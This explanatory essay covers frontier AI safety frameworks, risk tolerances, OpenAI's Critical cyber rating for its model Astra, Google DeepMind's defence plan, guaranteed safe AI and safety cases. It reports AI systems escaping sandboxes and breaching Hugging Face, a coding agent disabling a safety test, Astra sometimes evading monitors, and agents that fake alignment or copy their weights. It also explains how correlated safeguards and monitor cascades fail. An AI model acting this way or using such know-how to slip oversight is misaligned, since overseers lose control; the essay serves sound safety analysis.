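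OpenAI's cyber thresholds are based on what a model can do, whereas Google DeepMind's is based on the harm that would follow. For example, a model that can break into reasonably hardened networks is High under OpenAI's definition even if only fifty vetted security firms may use it. With access that limited, the model might add too little expected harm to reach Google DeepMind's threshold.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, an online essay, criticizes OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. It objects that a fivefold acceleration is far more permissive than Anthropic's twofold one, that OpenAI certifies the result itself, and that "generational improvement" and "several months" have no working definition. It proposes halting instead when an independent body finds that models can complete, half of the time, tasks that take a person two months. The threshold's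 "superhuman research scientist" clause is meant to give earlier warning, which partly answers the first objection, but it too lacks a definite test. The acceleration clause works only in retrospect. At OpenAI's own example of four weeks per generation, a company would go through three generations of models in the about three months it needed to confirm that it had crossed the threshold.

None of these thresholds states a probability of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores all twelve companies it covers below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, because they use words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without measurable conditions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the source of the company's thresholds, does define severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but it requires only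 that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of such harm. Its definition is also much narrower than the one in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which define a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The indicators are not derived from a risk tolerance either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the model's scores on biology tests with those of human experts. On a test of virology troubleshooting, the threshold is 31%, roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores, and Astra scored 56%. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, the threshold is 80%. Astra scored 63%, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers so that they cannot hide knowledge, which raises the score to 90%. Astra passed three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treats it as High. This is a sensible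 precaution, but matching a good virologist on a test does not show how many more attacks would succeed, so nobody can infer a risk tolerance from the 31% threshold. For the Critical level, OpenAI calls it "difficult" to set thresholds, and consulted 14 outside experts on its newest tests.

OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. In the worked example, suppose a rival's unprotected model has already raised each attempt's chance of success to 0.5%. A second model with the same abilities would add no further risk, so the calculation would permit its release without safeguards. Every company could reason this way, and the extra 0.08 attacks a year would remain. OpenAI promises to announce any adjustment, to make it only if overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and to stay more protective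 than the rival, but the standard would still depend partly on the least careful developer.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in its model Astra. It confirmed the level on 1 September and released the model two days later. Astra was the first model that OpenAI had placed at the Critical level in any category.

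Part of the evidence came from benchmarks. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model had memorized some of the answers. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported.

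Experts at OpenAI then tested Astra on real software, supervising it but giving it no ideas. It broke out of a browser's protective sandbox after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this copy of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. After another 12 hours, its attack also worked on the official release. On a hardened operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control within 12 hours.

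Tests by an outside firm, Irregular, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it had no success against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened critical systems, but the company describes successes against one browser and one operating system. Its framework allows it to weigh all the evidence together, and it chose the stricter label. A less cautious company could have argued from the same wording and results that Astra was still only High.

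The Critical label was clearer than the response it required. At that level, the April 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), it was still rewriting the framework on 18 August.

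OpenAI paused part of the work. It had already stopped some frontier training for two weeks after another of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It then resumed smaller-scale work under stricter controls, suspended any internal use of Astra that did not meet them, and held back a large training run until 28 August. In OpenAI's favour, it imposed these limits before it was sure that Astra was Critical. But the pause was only partial, whereas the framework called for a "halt", and the framework contained no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check the new safeguards. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

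OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the safeguards had to cover both criminal use of the model and unauthorized attacks by the model itself. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more reliably, added filters, and at first limited its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers to prevent criminal use. It also added a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task if the model attempts an unauthorized attack. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that these measures may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to security.

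OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group, decided that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. Nobody else can repeat that judgement from the published figures. In tests with prompts designed to defeat its training, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The remaining 8.5% is 68 times the share that the safeguards in the worked example may let through. The comparison is unfair to Astra, since the prompts were deliberately hard and refusal is only one layer of protection, but without a stated tolerance there is no fairer figure to use. Monitoring also became less effective as the model became more capable. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes evaded the company's monitors when instructed to.

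### A common floor

If each company writes its own thresholds and runs its own tests, outsiders cannot tell whether two companies are equally careful. Anterola and colleagues propose a shared minimum that any company could exceed, and a shared way to measure it.

For misuse, their common unit is expected harm. Much as Malcolm Murray's risk models do, they calculate the harm from each route of attack with and without AI, then add up the differences. They multiply the total by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. The factor is 1 for access through a public online service and lower for access limited to vetted customers. It can be higher than 1 for openly published weights, because users can copy the model and remove its protections.

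Suppose the floor is $1 billion of added harm a year and a model would add $5 billion if offered as a public service. If limiting access to vetted customers multiplies that harm by 0.1, it falls to $500 million, below the floor. If publishing the weights multiplies it by 3, it rises to $15 billion. This gives companies like OpenAI, which restricted Astra's strongest abilities, a way to show how much harm a restriction prevents.

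The inputs are hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues put the world's annual harm from cybercrime, without any help from AI, at about $500 billion, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. A model that increased cybercrime by 1% would add $5 billion of harm under the global estimate but $166 million under the FBI figure, so the choice of baseline alone could decide whether it crossed a $1 billion floor. Anterola and colleagues use the larger figure as a rough baseline because a threshold based only on reported losses would understate the harm. They describe their other inputs, including the factors for each kind of release, as illustrative and say better data should replace them.

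For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to set any number, and used the method to identify what evidence was missing. For automated AI research, they abandoned expected harm as a measure, since faster research could make many different dangers worse. They would instead measure the pace of AI progress, establish its normal trend, and check whether a new model breaks that trend. The test fits the wording used by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which each refer in some way to the speed of progress. Its weakness is that the pace has to change before anyone can measure the change, so a floor of this kind could trigger a slowdown but could not guarantee advance warning.

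A harmonised floor also needs a body to enforce it. Until one with audit powers exists, the proposal would let outsiders compare companies but not force them to comply.

### Training compute as a legal proxy

Lawmakers needed a threshold they could set without waiting for agreement on these questions, so they chose the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and applies its strictest requirements only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

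A developer can estimate the number of training operations before training starts. For most language models, it is about six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 400 billion × 15 trillion = 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so it would fall under the European presumption but not California's definition.

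This measure is crude, but it is hard to dispute, requires no access to the model, and is available before the model has any dangerous abilities to test. A KRI can be measured only once there is a model to examine, and the result depends on how hard the testers try.

Computation is still a poor measure of danger. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so more capable models gradually fall below a fixed threshold. A small model can learn from the outputs of a large one, and a specialised biology tool may need far less computation than a chatbot. A model can also become more dangerous after training, when somebody gives it better tools or more time to think. Conversely, a large model can exceed the threshold but be no use to an attacker. Under the AI Act, regulators can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a company can argue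 that its model above the threshold does not pose such a risk.

Compute thresholds make more sense as a way to decide who must do a risk assessment. They cannot replace the risk tolerance, because a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations might add almost no risk or a great deal.

### Whether a number is worth stating

The most serious objection to risk tolerances is that nobody can estimate the probabilities well enough to use them. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 looks exact, but the risk estimate compared with it may be wrong by a factor of ten, as in the worked example, or may leave out whole scenarios. A company under pressure to launch could also adjust the assumed number of attempts or the assumed uplift until the estimate fell below the limit, and the precise figure would make the result look scientific.

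*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives the main reply, that a company without a stated tolerance still has one, implied by the safeguards it chooses. Suppose the company in the worked example promises only "strong safeguards" and installs filters that stop 99% of the added risk. It has accepted a risk of 0.0008 a year, or 1 in 1,250, which is eight times the tolerance in the example, without having to say so or explain why that is acceptable. An explicit figure also lets outsiders notice if the company later relaxes its standards.

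The reply is persuasive about the tolerance but does not improve the estimates. People can choose a tolerance based on their values without knowing how dangerous a particular model is, but the estimate is a factual claim that can be badly wrong. Uncertainty about the estimate is a reason for a wider margin. If the uplift could be ten times higher than expected, the company in the example should design for a failure rate of 1 in 8,000. If it cannot reach that rate, or cannot show in a safety case that it has, it must either hold the model back or admit that it accepts more risk.

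It also follows that a company should not approve a release just because the calculated risk is below the limit. Anterola and colleagues use expected harm to help set capability thresholds, not to decide releases. That seems the right use for cyberattacks. For loss of control, which risk models handle worst, a company can state a tolerance but cannot reliably calculate whether it is within that tolerance. It therefore needs rules based on what it can observe, such as stopping work if a model disables its own monitoring and nobody can explain why.

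### Who should set the tolerance

AI companies currently decide how much risk is acceptable. The commitments from the 2024 Seoul summit leave each company to set its own thresholds, with input from others. Meta, for example, promises to keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels", but judges for itself what is acceptable. *The Conscience Fallacy* (Singhal, 2026) contrasts this approach with ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, which defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable and refers to society's current values to decide what is tolerable. According to the paper, a framework like Meta's can show that a model stays within its developer's limits, but this does not show that the public would accept the risk.

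Involving the companies makes sense because they know their models best and can change a threshold within weeks of a surprising test result. But they profit from a release, while most of the people an attack would harm have no say in it. A company also cannot see the total risk across all companies. If ten companies each accept a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, the public faces a risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year, and more if each company applies its limit separately to every model or type of attack. Only a public authority can set a limit for all the companies together and divide it among them.

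Legislatures have the best claim to make that choice, since they already decide how much risk people must accept from traffic, medicines and power stations, or appoint the bodies that do. So far, the California and New York laws specify a severity, with thresholds of 50 casualties and $1 billion, but not how probable such an event may be. California's SB 53 instead holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. The state can therefore enforce a company's risk tolerance only if the company states it precisely rather than writing "as appropriate". OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May 2026 to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules, but its own Preparedness Framework remained the foundation.

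Legislatures are poorly placed to do the rest. A statute that named a passing score on ExploitBench would have been out of date as soon as Astra got a perfect score. Regulators can revise such thresholds more quickly and can demand the evidence behind them, though they depend on the companies for much of it. The legislature could reasonably set the total risk and its severity, the regulator could turn these into minimum KRI and KCI thresholds, and each company could choose its own tests and any stricter limits. A legislature unwilling to name a figure could start by requiring every large developer to publish its own risk tolerance as a probability and a severity. The regulator could then add up the figures and report the total to the legislature.

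## Safeguards in the system and around it

Engineers have to build a system that stays within the limit on risk, whoever sets it. A framework should therefore tell designers which safeguards to prefer and how to combine them. Other industries have long experience of doing both. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) draw on their work with critical systems such as aircraft flight control to analyse how AI companies might develop and apply their frameworks.

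### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank safeguards in a hierarchy of controls. Ideally they remove the hazard. If they can't, they replace it with something less dangerous, then put a barrier between the hazard and people, then rely on procedures and training, and as a last resort hand out protective equipment. A factory that stops using a poisonous solvent no longer needs its workers to remember to wear masks around it. The lower safeguards are weaker mainly because they depend on people doing the right thing every time.

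The coding agent disabled a safety test at one in the morning, hours before anyone could halt it. The company could remove that hazard by giving the agent no permission to change safety tests, or contain it by letting the agent work only on a copy of the code. It could also require staff to review every change to a safety test before merging it. The review rule is the easiest to introduce, but it is the most likely to fail when staff are busy.

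The top of the hierarchy is hard to reach for general-purpose models, because the dangerous ability is often the one customers pay for. A model that finds flaws in browsers is useful both to people who repair browsers and to people who attack them. Developers therefore tend to keep the ability and add several weaker safeguards.

Chemical engineers call such safeguards layers of protection. A tank of reactive liquid may have a controller that keeps the temperature steady, an alarm that calls an operator, an automatic shutdown, a relief valve, and a wall to hold any spill. Engineers estimate how often each layer would fail when needed and multiply the estimates. They count a layer separately only if it would still work if the others failed, so an alarm and a shutdown that read the same thermometer do not count as two.

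### Google DeepMind's two lines of defence

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind intends to use layers of this kind. The plan covers AGI at the "Exceptional" level of the grid by Morris and colleagues, excluding physical tasks, and addresses only harms severe enough to damage humanity significantly.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" divides the harms that AGI could cause into four areas according to what drives them, since that determines which safeguards could help. In misuse, a person tells the AI to do something harmful that its developer does not want. In misalignment, the AI knowingly does such a thing itself. "Knowingly" is meant broadly and includes cases where training has convinced the AI that the harmful action is right. A mistake is harm that the AI causes without realising it, for example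 by overloading a power line that it did not know needed repair. Structural risks come from interactions among many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. The areas can overlap, as when a misaligned model recruits a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary testing, gradual release and automatic checks on the AI's actions to make severe mistakes much less likely. They point out that such practices have already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely rare. Their expectation may be too hopeful, because a widely used model, unlike a person, can make the same mistake in many places at once.

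Google DeepMind first tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, and adds safeguards against misuse only if it could. Removing the dangerous ability would be the best safeguard, but Shah and colleagues report that nobody has found a reliable way to do it and that it might spoil too many legitimate uses. The company instead trains the model to refuse harmful requests, monitors its use, and may restrict it to vetted customers. It also protects the weights from theft, partly by limiting how many employees can access them alone. Outside the company, defenders can use AI to fix flaws in critical infrastructure before attackers find them.

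A red team then tries to defeat these measures. Real attackers may work much harder than the testers, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the red team an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or loosened filters. They also want the red team to be separate from the people who built the safeguards, because the builders could easily miss the same problems again.

The first line of defence against misalignment is to train a model that pursues the goals its developer intended. Trainers can reward good behaviour only if they recognise it, which becomes difficult once the model knows more than they do. Few people could judge a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people to judge AI. For example, two copies of a model might show a human judge the flaws in each other's answers. The developer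 trains the model on these judgements, and also searches for unusual situations in which the model still behaves badly and adds them to the training.

In the second line of defense, the company assumes that the first has failed and treats the model like an employee who may be working against it. The company gives the model only the permissions its task requires, confines it to a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), and records and monitors what it does. A monitor that takes little compute checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a more capable one.

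The second line is valuable because the developer does not have to know whether alignment has worked. But the two lines are not fully separate, because AI systems do much of the supervising in both. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that a monitor might itself be misaligned and deliberately fail to report what it detects. They also warn that training a model against its monitor could teach the model to hide bad behaviour rather than stop it. A developer that heeds this warning has to give up a useful source of training data to keep the monitor reliable.

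### What the plan assumes, and what it leaves to governance

Shah and colleagues list the beliefs about AI development behind these choices:

- Developers will go on building AI by roughly the present methods, so safeguards can fit into existing ways of training and running models.
- Human ability is not a ceiling, so people cannot supervise the strongest systems without help from AI.
- Nobody knows when powerful AI will arrive, but 2030 is plausible, so developers should prefer safeguards that they can put in place quickly.
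- AI that does research may speed up its own development, leaving people little time to react, so AI may have to take over more of the safety work too.
- Abilities will not make large sudden jumps when the computing power and research behind them grow gradually, so developers can test their safeguards on one generation of models before relying on them for the next.

The plan depends most on the last of these. It concerns the size of each step, not its speed, so a year's progress could arrive in a month without contradicting it. If a developer needs six weeks to test its safeguards but produces a new generation of models every four weeks, its testing falls two weeks further behind with each generation, even if each is only a little more capable than the one before. To keep the benefit of gradual progress, the developer would have to test faster or build more slowly.

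A company that slows down alone may achieve little if a less careful rival overtakes it, and an attacker blocked by one company's safeguards can switch to another company's model. Shah and colleagues therefore call governance as important as the technical work, "if not more", and leave common standards and structural risks to governance. They also think society, not Google DeepMind, should decide which harms count as severe. Their plan also excludes new dangers from superintelligence.

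### Guaranteed safe AI

Shah and colleagues considered methods that offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but doubted that these would be ready in time. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues had argued for such methods in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They want AI systems to come with a quantitative safety guarantee, built from three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

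An AI that controls the gates of a reservoir makes a simple illustration. The specification is that the water must never rise above 500 cm. According to the world model, rivers add between 0 and 30 cm an hour and the gates can release up to 40 cm an hour. The designers add a rule that whenever the level is above 470 cm, the AI must release at least the excess over 470 in the next hour. The proof for that case takes one line:

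next level = level + inflow − release ≤ level + 30 − (level − 470) = 500

If the level is 470 cm or lower, even the largest inflow cannot raise it above 500 cm. The rule never requires a release of more than 30 cm, which the gates can manage. The AI can be as complicated as its designers like, and may weigh farmers' needs against the price of electricity, because a short program can correct any order that breaks the rule.

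The guarantee is only as good as the other two components. If a storm brings 45 cm an hour, a full reservoir overflows even with the gates wide open and no error in the proof. If a sudden release drowns somebody downstream, the AI has still met its specification, which covers only the water level.

A world model is "sound" if it leaves out nothing that could really happen, so the engineers could assume a larger inflow to be safe. But if they allow for 60 cm an hour, no rule can keep the water below 500 cm, because the gates release only 40 cm an hour. The world model has to include every real danger without allowing for so much that the system can't do its job.

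Hydrologists can probably find such a range for a reservoir, but critics doubt that anyone can do it for a general assistant that talks to people, writes software and spends money. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an online defence of the approach, names two critiques as the most substantial: an essay by Andrew Dickson on the limits of formal verification and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds called "Formal Verification is Overrated". One comment below the post dismisses as "risible" the idea that researchers could find world models that are both sound and useful, or verify any safety property that matters. In another, the commenter asks how anybody would write a specification to stop an AI from exploiting human psychology, and how much economically valuable work would remain if such AI were used only where proof is possible.

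Defenders of the proposal reply that critics hold it to a standard that was never part of it. Agustin_Martinez_Suñe points out that a specification can limit the probability of harm without requiring a failure rate of zero. The verifier can also be weaker than a full formal proof. On psychology, defenders present the approach as a way to use AI that may be too manipulative for people to deal with directly. People would keep such a system at a distance and accept only results that they can check. This answers the question about manipulation but concedes much of the one about valuable work, because a system that people may not talk to is far less useful as an assistant.

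Even with a proof, a system needs monitoring while it runs, because the proof depends on the world model. In the reservoir example, the reservoir still needs a gauge that warns when the inflow exceeds 30 cm. Another complaint in the comments is therefore unfair when it says that a real guarantee would make monitoring pointless. It does show, however, that "guaranteed" somewhat overstates the result.

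The verifier has become a much easier part of the proposal since 2024, because AI models can now write very long proofs that a computer checks. But the models cannot prove how large the next storm will be or supply a definition of manipulation that everybody accepts. Proof therefore seems most promising for components with a narrow job and a clear boundary. A sympathetic commenter on the defence also singles out software security as the part worth keeping. A sandbox built from verified software would strengthen Google DeepMind's second line of defence, and its designers would not need a mathematical model of the agent inside.

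### OpenAI's safeguards at three stages

OpenAI's sandbox failed in July 2026. The company's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were taking part in an internal test of hacking ability. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards to see everything they could do, so the test relied mainly on isolation to contain them.

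OpenAI began by redesigning its research systems. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that the company removed potentially vulnerable shared services, reduced accounts' standing permissions, and extended its security logs. Removing a service ranks at the top of the hierarchy of safeguards because a model cannot misuse a service that no longer exists.

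On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account, *Managing frontier AI risk*. It combines four kinds of safeguard: alignment, isolation, filters that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring with the power to intervene. The balance between them changes as a model moves from research to employee use and then public release, and the model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), summarises the stages roughly as follows.

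| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers train and test it in isolation | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Employees use it in their real work | Alignment, filters and monitoring |
| Public release | Individuals and organisations use it widely | Alignment, filters and later investigation |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think that alignment alone can yet prevent harm. A model in research has not finished its safety training, and it takes huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews individually. Research can also involve unusually large groups of agents, such as the 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

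Three barriers surround this work. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates the job from the computer it runs on, and a network boundary cuts the cluster off from the internet. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to get through these barriers. If a model does reach the internet, the system alerts security staff and pauses the work automatically, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

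A central system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the model, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into a program. If the Control Room breaks down, frontier research models stop producing output. Engineers call this failing safe. Railway brakes have done the same since the nineteenth century, coming on automatically when the air pressure drops.

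The 35 seconds begin only when somebody gives the order. On 20 September, a research model gained limited access to the internet. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the job stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks at two independent layers. An automatic pause avoids such a delay when a model reaches the internet. For other alarms, the delay also depends on who has the authority to halt the job.

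Internal deployment looks like the most delicate of the three stages. The model leaves isolation and can reach the internet, employees' Slack messages, and OpenAI's source code and internal infrastructure. Before granting this access, OpenAI tests how well the model is aligned and how easily a monitor can follow its actions. Some tests check for specific failures, such as getting round security restrictions, while others replay past work by Codex, the company's coding assistant. When employees use Codex, an automatic reviewer also sends risky actions back to them by default. Monitors look especially for confidential data leaving the company.

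This is a step down the hierarchy of controls, because OpenAI removes a barrier that limits the model whatever its goals are and relies more on tests of its behavior. The monitoring works best on models that write out their intentions as they reason, but the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that visible reasoning is becoming less dependable for oversight.

Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, has outsiders test its most capable models, and reviews the alerts from internal use. After release, AI agents and staff search across accounts for people using a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, or copying its abilities without permission. OpenAI limits some of the strongest abilities in cyber defence and the life sciences to vetted specialists. It has also held back models that needed more time to meet its standards, including GPT-6.1 Astra.

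Many of these requirements are specific enough for an outsider with access to check, which is an improvement on "sufficiently minimize". For example, an auditor could order a halt and time how long it takes. But OpenAI tightened the requirements only after its models had got out of their sandboxes. Shah and colleagues accept this "observe and mitigate" approach for ordinary risks but reject it for severe harms, because even the first such harm would be unacceptable. The July and September incidents were mild enough to learn from, and OpenAI does not claim its sandboxes are now impossible to breach.

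### Layers that fail together

Both companies call their approach "defence in depth". How much it protects them depends on whether the layers fail at the same time. Suppose a filter and a monitor each miss 1% of attacks. If their failures are independent, one attack in 10,000 gets past both (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001).

If half of each layer's misses come from a shared weakness, such as an unfamiliar language, each layer still misses 100 attacks in 10,000 attempts, but 50 of them are the same attacks. Each layer's other 50 misses are scattered among the remaining 9,950 attempts and coincide by chance about 50 × 50 ÷ 9,950 = 0.25 times. About 50 attacks get through both layers, compared with one if the layers were independent.

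| Share of each layer's misses with a common cause | Attacks that pass both layers, per 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| 1% | 2 |
| 10% | 11 |
| 50% | 50 |
| All | 100 |

The filter and the monitor, measured separately, each perform the same in every row. The company in the earlier worked example needed safeguards that fail no more than once in 800 attempts, or 12.5 times in 10,000. Two layers that fail independently would do far better than this target. If they share a tenth of their misses, they only just meet it, and if they share half, they let through four times as many attempts as it allows.

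Independence is hard to achieve. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have by chance, apparently because different people found the same parts of the problem difficult.

AI safeguards have more in common with one another than those programs did. A company may build its agent and its monitor from the same base model, so that both overlook the same things. This problem is extreme in amplified oversight, where two copies of the same model criticise each other. A misleading sentence in a model's explanation can fool both the monitor and the human reviewer who read it. A new model that is better at hacking also puts more strain on the sandbox, the filters and the monitor at the same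 time.

A designer should not count two monitors as two layers if the second examines only the cases the first flags. In Google DeepMind's cascade, a cheap monitor passes suspicious cases to a better one. This saves money and reduces false alarms, but the better monitor never examines what the cheap one missed. If each catches 90% of the harmful actions it examines, together they catch 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, less than either would catch alone. Two monitors that each examined everything, failed independently and could each stop an action would catch 99%.

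Layered safeguards are less effective against an attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt, because the attacker can work on one layer at a time. If two independent layers each miss 1% of attempts, a random attempt gets past both about once in 10,000 tries. An attacker who can find a trick for each layer separately and then combine them may need only about 200 tries.

Designers can reduce these problems by mixing different kinds of safeguards. A network block works without interpreting what a model writes, so a persuasive explanation cannot get past it. A monitor from another developer's model family is less likely to share the agent's blind spots, and a separate team is less likely to repeat the first team's assumptions. The company then has to test the layers together and count the attacks that pass all of them, instead of multiplying the results for each layer. To be 95% confident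 that the combined failure rate is below 1 in 800, testers need about 2,400 realistic attempts with no successes. For 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000, and they may have to start again for a new model.

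## Safety cases

A company that has tested its safeguards still has to decide whether the results are good enough to release the model. Developers in several dangerous industries justify such decisions with a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough" for a particular setting. Regulators in energy, chemicals and transport relied on design rules until accidents between the 1960s and 1980s raised doubts about that approach, because a firm could follow every rule without working out how its own plant might fail.

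### The parts of a safety case

In the worked example on risk tolerance, a company's safeguards could let through at most 0.125% of attempts at misuse, or 1 in 800. Its safety case would have five parts:

| Part | What the company supplies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The outcome it has achieved | Fewer than 1 in 800 attempts at misuse get past the safeguards |
| Context | The system and setting that the claim covers | This version of the model, with these filters, as a public online service |
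| Assumptions | Conditions it takes for granted | Nobody steals the weights, and attackers' methods improve slowly |
| Evidence | Test results and other facts | Thousands of simulated attacks, none of them successful |
| Argument | Reasons why the evidence supports the claim | The simulated attacks were as varied and skilful as real ones will be |

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for a hypothetical model with a trillion parameters. The developer claims the model has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. The case allows for a year of improvement from better prompts and tools, and for some further training. If the model improves by more than that, the developer has to write a new case. Reviewers presume the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

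*Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance* (Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues, 2019) says that evidence can come from the design, the development process, past experience, tests or formal analysis. Evidence is of little use without an argument linking it to the safety claim. For example, a low score on a virology test supports a claim of safety only if somebody explains why a model with that score could not help a bioterrorist in ways the test doesn't measure.

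A safety framework applies to a whole company, whereas a safety case covers one system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers every OpenAI model that falls under the Californian and European rules. A developer can use a safety case to show that it followed its framework for a particular model, but the developer also has to show that following the framework makes the model safe enough. OpenAI could prove that a model scored below its 31% threshold in virology and still have no safety case, because nobody has shown that models scoring below 31% are safe.

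Most arguments about AI contain steps that do not strictly follow. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want authors to acknowledge each such gap and give it special attention, and they accept that some doubt will always remain. Even a small doubt can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose the limit is a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and the company calculates 0.01%. A reviewer thinks there is one chance in ten that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 5%:

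overall risk = 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 5% ≈ 0.5%

That is five times the limit, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong. The company would gain almost nothing by adding tests to the part of the case the reviewer already believes.

### Four ways to argue that an AI system is safe

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli et al., 2024) sorts the possible arguments into four types: inability, control, trustworthiness and deference. For example, a company that wants its staff to use a coding agent might have to rule out the possibility that the agent copies its own weights to an outside computer.

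With an inability argument, the company tries to show that the agent could not do this even if nobody monitored it. A red team lists ways an unrestricted agent might try, then designs "proxy tasks" that the agent would need to be able to do to succeed, such as finding a password or getting a huge file past a firewall. Engineers train the agent on human demonstrations of these tasks, in case it fails only for lack of practice. If it still fails, the company has good evidence, provided that the training reliably brings out the agent's abilities and that the red team is about as good at finding strategies as the agent and its users. The agent must also remain incapable after release, when users may connect it to better tools.

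This argument weakens as models improve. An agent that narrowly fails a task today may succeed next month with better tools, so the safety margin shrinks before the agent passes any test. Once it passes, the company can no longer rule out that the agent could steal its weights by citing its lack of skill, although passing does not prove that it could. OpenAI was in this position in August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was at the Critical level for hacking.

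The company then needs a control argument, which is an argument that the agent cannot cause the harm with the safeguards in place. The company assumes that some copies of the agent, or some users, are trying as hard as they can to cause it. The evidence comes from red teams that attack the sandbox, filters and monitors together. Control also depends on limits to the agent's ability, since an agent that is good enough at hacking can break out of the sandbox. Better models therefore eventually weaken this argument too.

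In a trustworthiness argument, developers accept that the agent could do the harm and try to show that it won't. Testers check that the agent obeys its developer's rules in many different situations. They then have to show that it will keep obeying them after release, when millions of users may search harder than the testers did for ways to corrupt it, and when it will meet inputs too rare to have come up in testing. An agent that behaves well only while it waits for a good opportunity to do harm would pass every test. Clymer and colleagues suggest that researchers could either show that the agent is not faking or find out from its internal workings whether it represents its own actions as harmless. In 2024 they thought that both would probably require fundamental advances, and in November 2026 OpenAI still did not think that alignment alone could prevent harm.

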